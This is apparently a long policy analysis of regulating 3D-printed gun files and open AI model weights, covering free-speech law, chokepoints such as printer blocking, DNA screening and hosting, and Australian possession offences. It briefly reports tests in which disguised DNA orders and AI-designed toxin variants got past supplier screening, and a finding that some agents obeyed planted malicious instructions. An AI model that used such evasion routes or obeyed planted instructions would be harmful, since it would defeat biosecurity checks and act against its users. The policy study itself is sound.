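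Everytown Law, which had supported New Jersey in the case, welcomed the ruling in *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The title slightly overstates the ruling, because the judges found only that the plaintiffs hadn't shown a constitutional barrier and never considered whether New Jersey's law would survive scrutiny. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling also helps the other side, because technology companies can now cite it to argue that their code is speech if they can show that it is expressive.

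According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, no federal court has decided on the merits whether the First Amendment protects printable gun files. The paper cites a State Department spokesman who said the Justice Department had advised the 2018 settlement with Defense Distributed because the government would probably have lost on free speech grounds.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

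The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third Circuit considered what code does at the wrong stage. In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit first accepted that code was speech and then considered its function when judging the restriction. The Third Circuit instead uses function as a reason to demand more proof that the First Amendment applies at all.

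They compare code with threats and incitement. Threats and incitement can cause harm, but the Supreme Court treats them as speech and asks when the government may punish them. They add that the Court has extended protection to films, the internet and video games when each was new. They object that a plaintiff would have to explain an unfamiliar technology in expert detail just to get a hearing.

The objection about detail is somewhat persuasive for a lone hobbyist but less so for Defense Distributed, which knows its own files well and turned down the chance to describe them. Blackman and Flores do point to some detail in the complaint, which said that the files "do not self-execute" and that a user needs other software and human judgment to make anything from them.

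The petition presents the case as a clean choice between two rules about code, but Krause also found that the complaint failed to identify which files New Jersey had banned. Adopting the Sixth Circuit's rule would not fix that problem. The Supreme Court could also take the case only to settle the petition's first question, the argument over Texas and New Jersey, without addressing code.

A court outside the Third Circuit has already drawn on its factors. California sued CTRLPew, a Florida company, in February over its gun designs, and the company sued in response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). Two weeks after Krause's ruling, a federal judge in Florida found her approach persuasive and refused the company temporary protection because it had supplied too few facts, Blackman and Flores report.

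According to the Supreme Court's docket for case No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey's attorney general waived her right to respond on 18 September, as states often do when they expect the Court to reject a petition. But the Court requested a response on 24 September. After a month's extension, she filed a brief opposing review on 25 November. By early December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

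A request for a response usually means that at least one justice wants to hear from the other side before voting. The justices almost never take a case without a response, so the request improves the plaintiffs' chances, but the Court still turns down most petitions for which it requests one.

### Applying the five factors to weights

A computer calculates a model's weights during training, so no person writes them. The 2024 Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* treats this as close to decisive against counting weights as speech. It notes that leading experts needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin to understand how a medium-sized model works. In this respect, weights are further from speech than object code, which is translated from code that a person wrote.

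The developer could reply that weights aren't functional code either, because they do nothing until a separate program runs them. Defense Distributed said something similar about its files, but its complaint was still dismissed.

Most people who download weights use them to run the model. Researchers also study the weights themselves to learn how a model represents a fact or what fine-tuning has changed. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered biology models, which other scientists can now examine. The Ninth Circuit relied on this sort of evidence in Bernstein's case, so a developer would help its case by giving the court a list of papers that depend on its weights.

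A company that uploads weights is sending them to people, but only a computer reads them. Researchers who exchange small models are closer to the programmers in Corley's case, but the Second Circuit protected code that programmers could learn from by reading it. A scientist who studies weights is more like a biologist examining a culture of bacteria from a colleague. The paper about the culture is certainly speech, but few people would call the culture itself speech, even if it is essential to the research.

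Developers publish weights mainly so that people can use the model, though some also want to make a point about openness. Cody Wilson also had a political message when he released the Liberator. Under Krause's reasoning, the message behind a release isn't enough to make the file itself speech. Otherwise, anyone could get free speech protection for ransomware by publishing it as a protest.

The developer's best chance of defeating a ban on free speech grounds is to argue that the weights file communicates something, because a language model produces language. Nobody learns anything from reading raw weights, but anyone who runs them can get an essay, a poem or a political argument. A court would have to decide whether the weights communicate that output or whether people just use them to make it.

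### Two answers

The 2024 Lawfare article takes the second view. A video game may carry its designer's story to the player, but developers build a language model to produce nearly any text, including claims that neither the developers nor the user know or believe. The article therefore compares models to tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech. It concedes that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would rightly fail. Another Lawfare article also argues that there is no general right to distribute weights.

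Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are a special case because they model expressive activity. On this view, the way developers make them and the material they use give the models a clear claim to count as "pure speech", so a restriction would face strict scrutiny. The point is contestable, according to the article, and lawmakers could still regulate AI systems if they paid closer attention to what exactly they are regulating.

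Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends the related claim that AI output is speech, not conduct. He argues that treating it as conduct would be worse, because the government could then decide what answers AI may give. That is a serious worry about laws that restrict AI's answers. A ban on publishing weights is a different sort of restriction if the developer can still offer the same model on its own servers, where users can ask it the same questions.

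A developer might also argue that a model reflects the developer's choices about training data and how the model should answer. Blackman and Flores quote Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote in a 2024 case about social media that an algorithm may just carry out people's expressive choices. But in the same opinion, she wondered whether that would still be true if a platform let a language model decide which posts were hateful.

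Under the Third Circuit's factors, weights that a company publishes for general use look more like a tool than like speech. The answer is less clear for a small model that a university team publishes with a paper, mainly for other researchers. Because the ruling requires courts to consider the use that a law restricts, the same file might be protected in one case and not in another. A regulator could strengthen its legal position by exempting sharing between researchers, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

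A win for Defense Distributed at the Supreme Court wouldn't settle whether free speech law protects model weights. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, and nobody reads or writes weights for that purpose. A win would help developers mainly by making judges less willing to end a case at the first question.

### Would a ban survive if weights were speech?

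The 2024 Lawfare article discussed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or take precautions against their misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Developers can't enforce most precautions on published weights, so the bill would have prevented the release of some open models. The article argues that the bill would have survived intermediate scrutiny because preventing mass casualties is plainly an important interest and the bill restricted models based on what they could do.

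It compares such a rule to a ban on fires during a drought, which is lawful even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning an effigy. It also describes a version that might fail, in which officials reject every developer's safety certificate without reading it.

A court that didn't want to rule broadly on AI could avoid deciding whether the First Amendment covers model weights. The Supreme Court took this approach in January 2025, when it upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny.

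Strict scrutiny would be much harder for the government to satisfy, but not impossible. In 2010 the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a law against helping foreign terrorist groups, and upheld it even as applied to people who wanted to teach such groups peaceful ways to resolve disputes. A government with good evidence that a model could help someone start a pandemic would have a reasonable argument.

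Either way, the government would need evidence, and estimates of marginal risk would become part of the case. A ban would be easier to defend for a model well ahead of anything people can already download than for one that matches several available models. The judges in Corley's case upheld a ban on a program that was already widely available, but they were applying intermediate scrutiny to a law that protects copyright. Under strict scrutiny, a court would probably ask what the government gains by blocking an American model when Chinese companies already give away models with the same ability.

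### Building the safeguards into a licence

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (October 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech. He argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to settle the question.

The courts have long required safeguards when officials license speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system of film censorship, under which a cinema owner who was refused a licence had to sue and might wait months for a ruling. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, and that to stop a film it must go to court itself and prove its case there. Officials also need clear standards, because otherwise they can refuse whatever they dislike.

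| Safeguard | What it could mean for weights | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | A named test and a limit, published before developers start training | The June 2026 letter to Anthropic did not explain what military use the government feared |
| Short deadline | A decision within, say, 60 days of receiving the model | The State Department took almost two years to rule on the Liberator files |
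| Prompt court review | A judge hears the dispute within weeks, with secret evidence in a closed session | In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not review changes to the list of controlled weapons |
| Burden on the government | The agency must show that the model exceeds the limit | Defense Distributed had to ask for a ruling on each of ten files |

If courts later decided that weights aren't speech, these safeguards would only have made the agency work faster and explain its decisions better than the law required. Without the safeguards, a single ruling that weights are speech could invalidate the whole licensing system, quite possibly while a dangerous model was waiting for a decision.

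The deadline is the difficult part, because testing a model for help with biological weapons takes longer than watching a film. Missing the deadline is also more serious for the agency than for a film censor, since the weights of a dangerous model can't be recalled once they are released. A workable rule might let the agency ask a judge for more time if it can show worrying early results. The developer could meanwhile offer the model on its own servers, which would reduce the harm from the delay.

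### Outside the United States

Few other countries' free speech laws limit advance licensing this strictly. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows necessary and proportionate restrictions, for instance for public safety. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints very carefully but does not presume that they are invalid. When Ron Fouchier's employer challenged the licence for his bird flu paper, the Dutch judges focused mostly on the exemptions in the export rules. A Chinese developer has no realistic prospect of using free speech law to overturn a publication ban.

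American courts could still affect foreign models, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights were speech, an American could challenge a US ban on downloading a Chinese model, even if the company that made it could not.

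## Controlling parts, machines, materials and hosting instead of files

New Jersey has repeatedly been in court over gun files since 2018. A government can avoid much of that dispute by regulating a chokepoint, something the file's user still needs, instead of the file itself. Someone with a gun file needs a printer and some metal parts, someone with a virus's genetic sequence needs DNA, and someone with model weights needs computers.

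A good chokepoint is hard for users to do without, comes from only a few companies, and can be checked without much burden on honest users. Electricity meets the first two conditions for printed guns but not the third, because people wouldn't accept a background check to use a printer.

### Gun kits and *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Most ghost guns came from kits, and until 2022 the ATF didn't treat most kits as firearms. A buyer therefore needed no background check, and the seller didn't have to add a serial number. According to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, many kits took less than 30 minutes to assemble. One company, Polymer80, made more than 88% of the identifiable ghost guns recovered at crime scenes between 2017 and 2021.

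In April 2022 the ATF changed its definitions so that a kit counts as a firearm if a buyer can "readily" turn it into a working gun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Whether a kit meets that test depends on the time, skill, equipment and expense involved. Sellers of such kits must put a serial number on them and run background checks, but anyone who may legally own a gun can still buy a kit and build it.

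Manufacturers and gunsmiths sued, arguing that the new definitions went beyond the law Congress had passed. Two lower courts agreed, but in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people use words like "weapon" for unfinished objects whose purpose is obvious. He added that some kits take no more work to turn into a working gun than a starter pistol, which the law explicitly covers. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court only had to find that it was lawful for some kits. A seller can still argue that the rule doesn't cover a particular kit.

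The ruling didn't consider the right to bear arms, but a federal judge in Texas did in August 2026. The judge held that the rule conflicts with a colonial tradition of making guns at home, according to Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*. The order protects Defense Distributed and present and future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026). If the order survives appeal, a kit buyer may be able to avoid the rule by joining the foundation.

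#### Recoveries before and after the rule

The kit rule took effect in August 2022. The Trace collected figures from several police departments and from a court filing by cities that supported the rule.

| Place | Ghost guns recovered in 2022 | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 516 | 347 |
| New York City | 436 | 400 |
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 |
| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 |
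| Washington, D.C. | 500 | 407 |

California recovered nearly 11,000 ghost guns in 2021, and the number fell by more than 23% over the next two years. The governor's office puts the drop at 37% by 2025 in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The ATF reported a 36% fall in guns made from kits between 2022 and 2023, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

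The federal rule was not the only cause of the decline. California passed its own restrictions in 2022, and lawsuits helped put Polymer80 out of business. Gun crime was also falling across the country, but that explains little of California's decline, because police there kept recovering ordinary guns at about the same rate. By contrast, the Chicago Tribune (2025) found that Chicago police had recovered about 400 ghost guns in each of the last few years, even though Illinois restricted them in 2022.

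Some buyers probably switched to printing. The ATF noticed more printed guns as kits declined, and Everytown counted more than 300 in about twenty cities in 2024. But the decline in California alone was about 2,500 guns a year by 2023. Although the figures are too incomplete to trace individual buyers, they suggest that most people who lost access to an easy kit didn't start printing guns instead.

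### Printers that refuse to print guns

New York and California have now turned to controlling the printers themselves. Printers are a less promising target for control than gun kits because almost everyone who buys a printer wants it for something other than making guns. More than 3 million 3D printers exist worldwide, and some cost only a few hundred dollars, according to the Associated Press report *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026).

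#### How the software would recognise a gun part

To print an object, a user opens a digital model of it in a program called a slicer, which cuts the shape into thin layers and writes instructions for the printer. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, carries them out. *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of the bill, describes two places for a check.

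A check in the slicer can examine the whole shape, but it only works if the printer rejects jobs from any other slicer, including the free ones that many owners prefer. A check in the firmware works with any slicer, but it has to recognise a gun part from the printer's movement instructions.

Either way, the software would compare the shape, dimensions and other features of each job with a library of known gun parts, and block anything too similar. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology was mature and ready for this use. Photocopiers already block copies of many banknotes, but they rely on a pattern that central banks print on the notes, and gun designers won't add a similar marker to their designs.

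New York's law lets the state build the library and include scans of seized guns. It also requires safeguards against misuse, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*. Like the biology documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out and withheld, the library would be useful to the people it is meant to stop. But a leak would add little risk if most of the files came from public websites.

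#### Evasion and false alarms

Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, thinks the New York law could be a "complete game changer", according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. The California Rifle & Pistol Association adds that criminals can buy printers in other states.

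Stricter matching would catch more altered designs but block more harmless objects. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave Lieb the example of an S-shaped wall hook, which might resemble a part that turns a semiautomatic rifle into a machine gun. Mir also worries about privacy if printers send every design to an online service for checking.

Even a fairly accurate check would mostly block harmless jobs, because few print jobs are gun parts. Suppose that owners send a million jobs to their printers and 100 are gun parts. If the software catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it also blocks 9,999 harmless jobs, so about 99% of the jobs it blocks are harmless. If it wrongly blocked only one harmless job in 10,000, it would still block about 100 of them, more than the 90 gun parts it catches. These numbers are invented, but a regulator should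 ask for the real ones before accepting a claim that a program is "99% accurate".

The software has a better chance of blocking exact copies of popular files, which are what a teenager is likely to download. Everytown, which sponsored the California bill, cites several teenagers caught making guns at home, including a 14-year-old. A check that stopped only beginners would still prevent some harm, though perhaps not enough to justify changing every printer.

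#### When the laws would take effect

New York's law requires officials to convene a group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect in mid-June 2026. The experts have a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to issue rules. The ban on selling printers without blocking technology begins a year after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE* (2026). If everyone uses all the time allowed, the ban will begin in about June 2029. If the experts find that blocking isn't technically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until the experts decide that it is.

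California's governor signed a similar bill on 26 September 2026. Earlier versions would have banned the sale, from December 2029, of printers without blocking technology, and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. Legislators removed the criminal offence first and then the fixed date, according to the version history in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). The final law instead depends on ASTM International, which writes technical standards for industry.

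From July 2027, California officials must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, they have two years to write rules, and the sales ban follows a year later. They may stop checking if none exists by 1 July 2029, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026). *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that printers people already own are exempt.

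In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) argues that the law will never take effect, because many gun parts have the same shape as harmless ones and ASTM can't write a standard for telling them apart. That seems too confident, since a standard could set tolerable error rates instead of requiring perfect detection. But he is right that designers can disguise a new part, and the legislators' decision to wait for ASTM suggests they had doubts too.

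*"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that if New York and California require blocking, manufacturers may add it to printers everywhere to avoid making separate models. Buyers in other states would then have fewer ways around the laws but would also get the false alarms.

### Sites that delete gun files

Design-sharing sites have been removing gun files since Thingiverse did so in 2012. In August 2018 Facebook began blocking links to sites that hosted them. In 2025, after pressure from Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg, Thingiverse agreed to scan new uploads automatically for gun files. None of this involves a court case over free speech, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not what private sites choose to host.

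Deleting files has had little effect on people who know what they are looking for. Deterrence Dispensed, for example, shared its designs through LBRY, a file-sharing network designed to work without a central host. Others can set up their own sites, as Defense Distributed did, for a few dollars a month, so there will always be many suppliers.

Deleting files probably helps most where children and casual browsers might come across them. It barely inconveniences honest users, so large sites have little reason not to do it, but regulators shouldn't count it as control over the files.

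### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a gene usually types the sequence into a supplier's website and receives the DNA by post. A careful supplier checks the order in several steps:

1. Staff confirm who the customer is and whether they work somewhere that could plausibly need the DNA.
2. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. If a stretch matches, an expert decides whether it matters, since many harmless genes resemble genes in pathogens.
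4. If it does, the supplier asks the customer about the project, and refuses the order if the answers are unsatisfactory.

False alarms do much less harm when an expert reviews them than they would on a printer. A researcher whose order triggers one may lose a day answering questions, whereas a printer would block the job.

Several leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on common screening checks. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Membership is voluntary, and a supplier that skips screening saves the cost of the experts needed for it.

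#### What got through

In 2006 *The Guardian* bought a short, altered piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a home address in London. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ran a more thorough test in 2023. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, disguising the orders to test whether the suppliers' software would detect them. Thirty-six suppliers sent the DNA.

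The fragments were harmless by themselves, and the suppliers broke no law by selling them. But someone who could assemble such fragments would need only one careless supplier, and nearly all the suppliers in this test failed to catch the orders.

Microsoft researchers and colleagues tested the software in a different way, in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI tools to design, but not make, tens of thousands of altered versions of toxins and other dangerous proteins. Some screening programs missed many of them. The team warned the programs' makers before publishing, and the makers improved the programs. The updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Suppliers can therefore tighten their screening after someone finds a weakness, but nobody can tighten control over a file that is already public.

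Screening also depends on what counts as dangerous and who is ordering. David Evans's team bought the DNA for its horsepox virus from a commercial supplier. Evans was a known university virologist and horsepox doesn't harm people, so the supplier had no obvious reason to refuse.

Small laboratory machines that make DNA could weaken the chokepoint further. Today they mostly produce short pieces, which a skilled user has to join. If they improve, the check will have to move into the machine, where it will have some of the same problems as the blocking software in a printer.

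#### US rules since May 2025

Under the Biden administration's 2024 framework, scientists were to buy DNA only from suppliers that said they screened their orders, as a condition of federal funding. President Trump's order of 5 May 2025, which suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, also gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed that August without a new version, leaving suppliers unsure which rules to prepare for.

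The administration supported screening. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen, and for the government to enforce this instead of trusting suppliers' own statements. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, so that someone refused by one company couldn't simply try the next.

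Rules of this kind still wouldn't cover a private buyer with no federal funding. That is a serious gap, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to be federally funded. Congress could close it by requiring every supplier that sells in the United States to screen all its customers.

### How the four compare

| Rank | Chokepoint | Can users do without it? | Suppliers | Cost to honest users | Result so far |
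|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun kits | Yes, but other routes take more skill or money | One company dominated | A background check and a serial number | Recoveries fell in most places with figures |
| 2 | DNA suppliers | Rarely | Dozens, with most capacity in one consortium | Usually small | In one test, 36 of 38 sent disguised fragments |
| 3 | 3D printers | Yes, with an older or homemade printer | Many | False alarms, restricted software and less privacy | No sales ban yet |
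| 4 | File-sharing sites | Easily | Practically unlimited | Almost none | The files stayed available |

The rule on gun kits ranks first because buyers wanted convenience and the rule removed it. DNA suppliers are in some ways a better point of control, since few people can make long DNA themselves. Screening by suppliers would probably rank first if the law required all of them to do it and someone regularly tested whether they did. The printer laws may still turn out better than they look, but most of the burden falls on people who have no interest in guns.

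### Hosts and computers for open weights

Most of these controls have equivalents for model weights. Controlling the sites that distribute the weights is the weakest, as it is for gun files, because people who already have copies can upload them elsewhere. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an abusive message board. People had already downloaded it more than a thousand times, and copies appeared on other sites.

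Users may move a deleted model to another large site. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Model weights are a little harder to spread than gun files because they are larger. Downloading Kimi K3's 1.5 terabytes over a 100-megabit home connection takes around 33 hours, and few volunteers will keep a spare copy. But any company that wants to run the model can easily store it, and more copies can be made from any one that survives.

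#### Companies that run models for customers

Most people use the largest open models through a hosting company, which can monitor use and close accounts much as the developer of a closed model does. Hosting is probably the best place to apply controls on very large open models, because controls there affect only people who use the models and leave researchers free to study the weights.

Competition weakens control through hosting. Several companies host the same model, so a customer banned by one can get identical answers from another, perhaps abroad. Hosts could share the names of customers they have banned for serious misuse, as the AI Action Plan proposes for DNA suppliers. Those customers would need a way to appeal, since one company's mistake could otherwise exclude them everywhere. Monitoring also reduces honest customers' privacy, and a hospital, for example, may have chosen an open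 model to avoid being monitored.

#### Rented machines

A customer can avoid the host's safeguards by renting bare machines and installing the model on them. The cloud company can then see that the customer is using a lot of chips, but normally can't see the questions and answers. It can still check who the customer is, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs.

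Such reports would be more useful for finding someone who trains a dangerous model than someone who misuses a finished one. Training a leading model uses thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide. Running one takes far fewer chips, and an attacker's use looks much like any other customer's.

Price won't stop a well-funded criminal either. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for Kimi K3. If each rents for $3 an hour, which is only an assumption, the system costs $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. A gang that expects a large ransom can afford that. Criminals already hide their identities by renting computers through stolen accounts and shell companies, so an identity check would have to require more than a valid credit card.

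#### Hardware, and what happens as small models improve

Nvidia designs most of the leading chips for the largest models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those. This concentration makes new chips an unusually good chokepoint for training, which is why export controls focus on them. Restricting new chips is less effective at preventing people from running a published model, because companies around the world already own millions of suitable chips.

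The model can also run on fewer chips than Moonshot recommends. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eleven can just hold 1.5 terabytes of weights. Running the model takes some additional memory, and a company with many customers needs many more chips, but a single user who accepts slow responses needs far fewer than 64.

Smaller models need much less hardware. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to fit on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one to run on a device with 16 gigabytes, which many ordinary laptops have. No cloud company or host is involved when a model runs on a laptop.

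Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a good gaming graphics card, costing around $2,500, could run open models as capable as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. At the time, open models of any size lagged the best models by about three months on average. The need for big machines therefore seems to have delayed home use of equally capable models by roughly another three to nine months. The estimate is more than a year old, and because it relies on general benchmarks, it may understate the delay for long tasks such as a complete cyberattack.

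A dangerous ability is likely to appear first in a closed model, then in an open model that needs a data centre, and some months later in an open model that runs on a home computer. Controls on hosting and chips can work only while the open models with that ability still need a data centre. A regulator who relies on these controls should track how capable the best home-sized models are and have another measure ready for when they gain the ability.

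### Defending what an attacker would target

Defences at the target don't depend on which model an attacker uses or where it runs. For cyberattacks, this mainly means fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack began, but WannaCry still disrupted hospitals and companies in many countries because they hadn't installed it. A government that expects a strong open model in four months could therefore use the time to help hospitals and water companies install software fixes.

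DNA screening defends against biological weapons at a later stage, when someone tries to obtain the DNA. A model on a private laptop can suggest a sequence, but it can't make the DNA. Screening would also work against people who got their information from a closed model or a textbook, which is a strong argument for improving it whatever happens to open weights. The Microsoft test suggests that suppliers will have to keep updating their screening software as AI design tools improve.

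Some harms have no single point where controls could stop them. A fraudster with a model that writes convincing messages needs only an email account to reach victims. Banks can delay unusual payments and phone companies can block fake numbers, but each measure stops only some kinds of fraud. For such harms, controls outside the model are a poor substitute for deciding carefully whether to release it.

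### Barring American companies from Chinese models

In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington discussed a different control, which would stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned sanctions, and another option was the Entity List, to which the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

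One argument for such a measure is that Chinese developers shouldn't profit from copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of training Kimi K3 by distillation. Another argument is security. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A company that gives such an agent access to its email takes a risk, even if nobody in China intended the weakness. Some supporters also fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese technology.

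Anthropic competes with open models but opposes a blanket ban on them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated one, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He would instead restrict exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Under this approach, a government could still act against a particular model that failed the tests. The first two measures would also benefit Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors.

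Nvidia also opposes a blanket ban and wants regulators to concentrate on specific risks and misuse. It has a commercial interest in open models, because everyone who runs one needs chips. The two companies agree about leaving most models alone, but Nvidia has long objected to the alternative of tighter limits on chip exports.

Existing legal tools may not suit a ban on open weights. The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a listed company, so it doesn't obviously forbid them to download weights the company gives away. Treasury sanctions can forbid dealings more broadly, but US sanctions law exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Lawyers would argue over whether weights qualify, much as they argue over whether weights are speech. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement such a ban at all.

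The proposal does badly on all three tests as a way to prevent misuse. Criminals don't need an American company's permission, they can get the weights from many sites, and the burden falls entirely on businesses that obey the law. Some of those businesses use the models to find flaws in their own software, so a ban could make them easier to attack.

A ban makes more sense when its purpose is to protect the user. A government might reasonably keep a model that obeys planted instructions out of power stations and its own offices, as governments already do with some foreign telecoms equipment. The case for such a ban rests on tests of the particular model, and it would apply equally to an American model that failed them.

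## Punishing possession and suing publishers

When controls on parts, machines and hosts don't stop people from using a public file, governments can prosecute those who keep it or make something with it. Officials and victims can also sue whoever published it or made money from it. Australia has relied mainly on prosecution, while American states and cities have relied heavily on lawsuits.

### Possession offences in Australia

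In November 2015 New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, made it a crime to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine. Under the *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015*, the maximum sentence is 14 years, the same as for possessing a pistol without authority. Possession includes controlling a file on someone else's computer, even if the computer is abroad. Prosecutors don't have to show that the accused meant to print anything.

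The Act protects people who had no reason to know they had the file, and people who received it without asking for it and promptly tried to get rid of it. Researchers need written approval from the state's attorney general. The "public benefit" defence covers only law enforcement and the administration of justice, and the defendant's motives don't count. A journalist who downloaded a file to show how easy it was to get would therefore have no obvious defence.

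The definition of a blueprint is also loose. The Conversation's *The legal minefield of 3D printed guns* points out that the definition could cover a photograph of a technical drawing but might not cover the movement instructions that a printer follows.

Sicen Sun, an accounts manager in Sydney, was the first person in Australia to face sentencing for possessing a gun blueprint, according to CIO Australia's *Sci-fi fan faces sentencing*. He had printed replica guns and advertised one online for $1 million. The judge thought he posed very little risk because none of the guns could take ammunition, and gave him a 12-month suspended sentence, according to Illawarra Mercury's *Man sentenced over 3D-printed gun he tried to sell for $1 million*.

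A more serious case ended in January 2026, when Ordie Olah was sentenced to 18 months in jail for possessing a blueprint and a printed gun part. 2EC's *Olah sentenced to 18 months in jail over 3D gun offences* (2026) reports that he also had unlicensed ammunition and had been convicted of similar offences in 2020. There seems to be no public count of prosecutions, but O'Brien Solicitors' *3D printed guns NSW* says sentences usually fall well below the maximum and prosecutors often bring several charges together.

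The offence also lets police charge someone after finding a file but no gun. In 2021 officers investigating imported gun parts charged a man over a blueprint that they said was on his phone (Australian Federal Police, *Man charged by NSW JCTT for possessing plans for firearms*, 2021). The following year police charged another man over files for a semi-automatic gun and an assault rifle, allegedly on a memory card (Australian Federal Police, *Port Macquarie man charged over firearm blueprints*, 2022). In most of these cases an import, an advertisement or something else had first drawn attention. Police are unlikely to notice someone who downloads a file and tells nobody.

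Most Australian states and territories now have a similar ban. The national government added its own after gunmen killed fifteen people at Bondi in December 2025. According to SBS's *Australia has strict gun laws but is now a hotspot*, police reported finding printed parts for a shotgun loading device where the alleged attackers had stayed. The national offence covers material obtained online and carries up to five years in prison. In July 2026 police charged a man in Katoomba, west of Sydney, with this offence. They had also seized gun parts, imitation guns and live ammunition, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Blue Mountains man charged for allegedly manufacturing illegal firearms* (2026).

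The files have remained available despite the bans. The Australian Institute of Criminology surveyed 9,951 adults in late 2024 for *Availability and purchase of digital firearms products among online Australians* (2026). Of these, 2.4% had seen gun files or similar products for sale on the public internet, and 0.9% had seen them on the darknet, which can only be reached with special software. About 1.1% said that they or someone they knew had bought or traded such products.

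Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, told SBS that he had counted 392 reported incidents involving printed guns in Australia since 2013, with a sharp rise after 2020. He works from media reports, so part of the rise may reflect greater press interest. There might also have been more incidents without the bans. Dass warns that strict enforcement could drive the trade to places where police see less of it.

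A government can punish someone for making a gun without having a blueprint offence. In 2021 police in Adelaide searched the home of Artem Vasilyev, a former defence employee, and found a printed semi-automatic rifle, a printer and a manual. He pleaded guilty to 22 firearm offences and received four years and nine months, though a court acquitted him of terrorism charges. South Australia's blueprint offence began only in February 2026. It is milder than the New South Wales offence in one respect, since licensed owners may keep a blueprint of a gun they lawfully own, according to South Australia Police's *New legislation 3D digital blueprints for firearms*.

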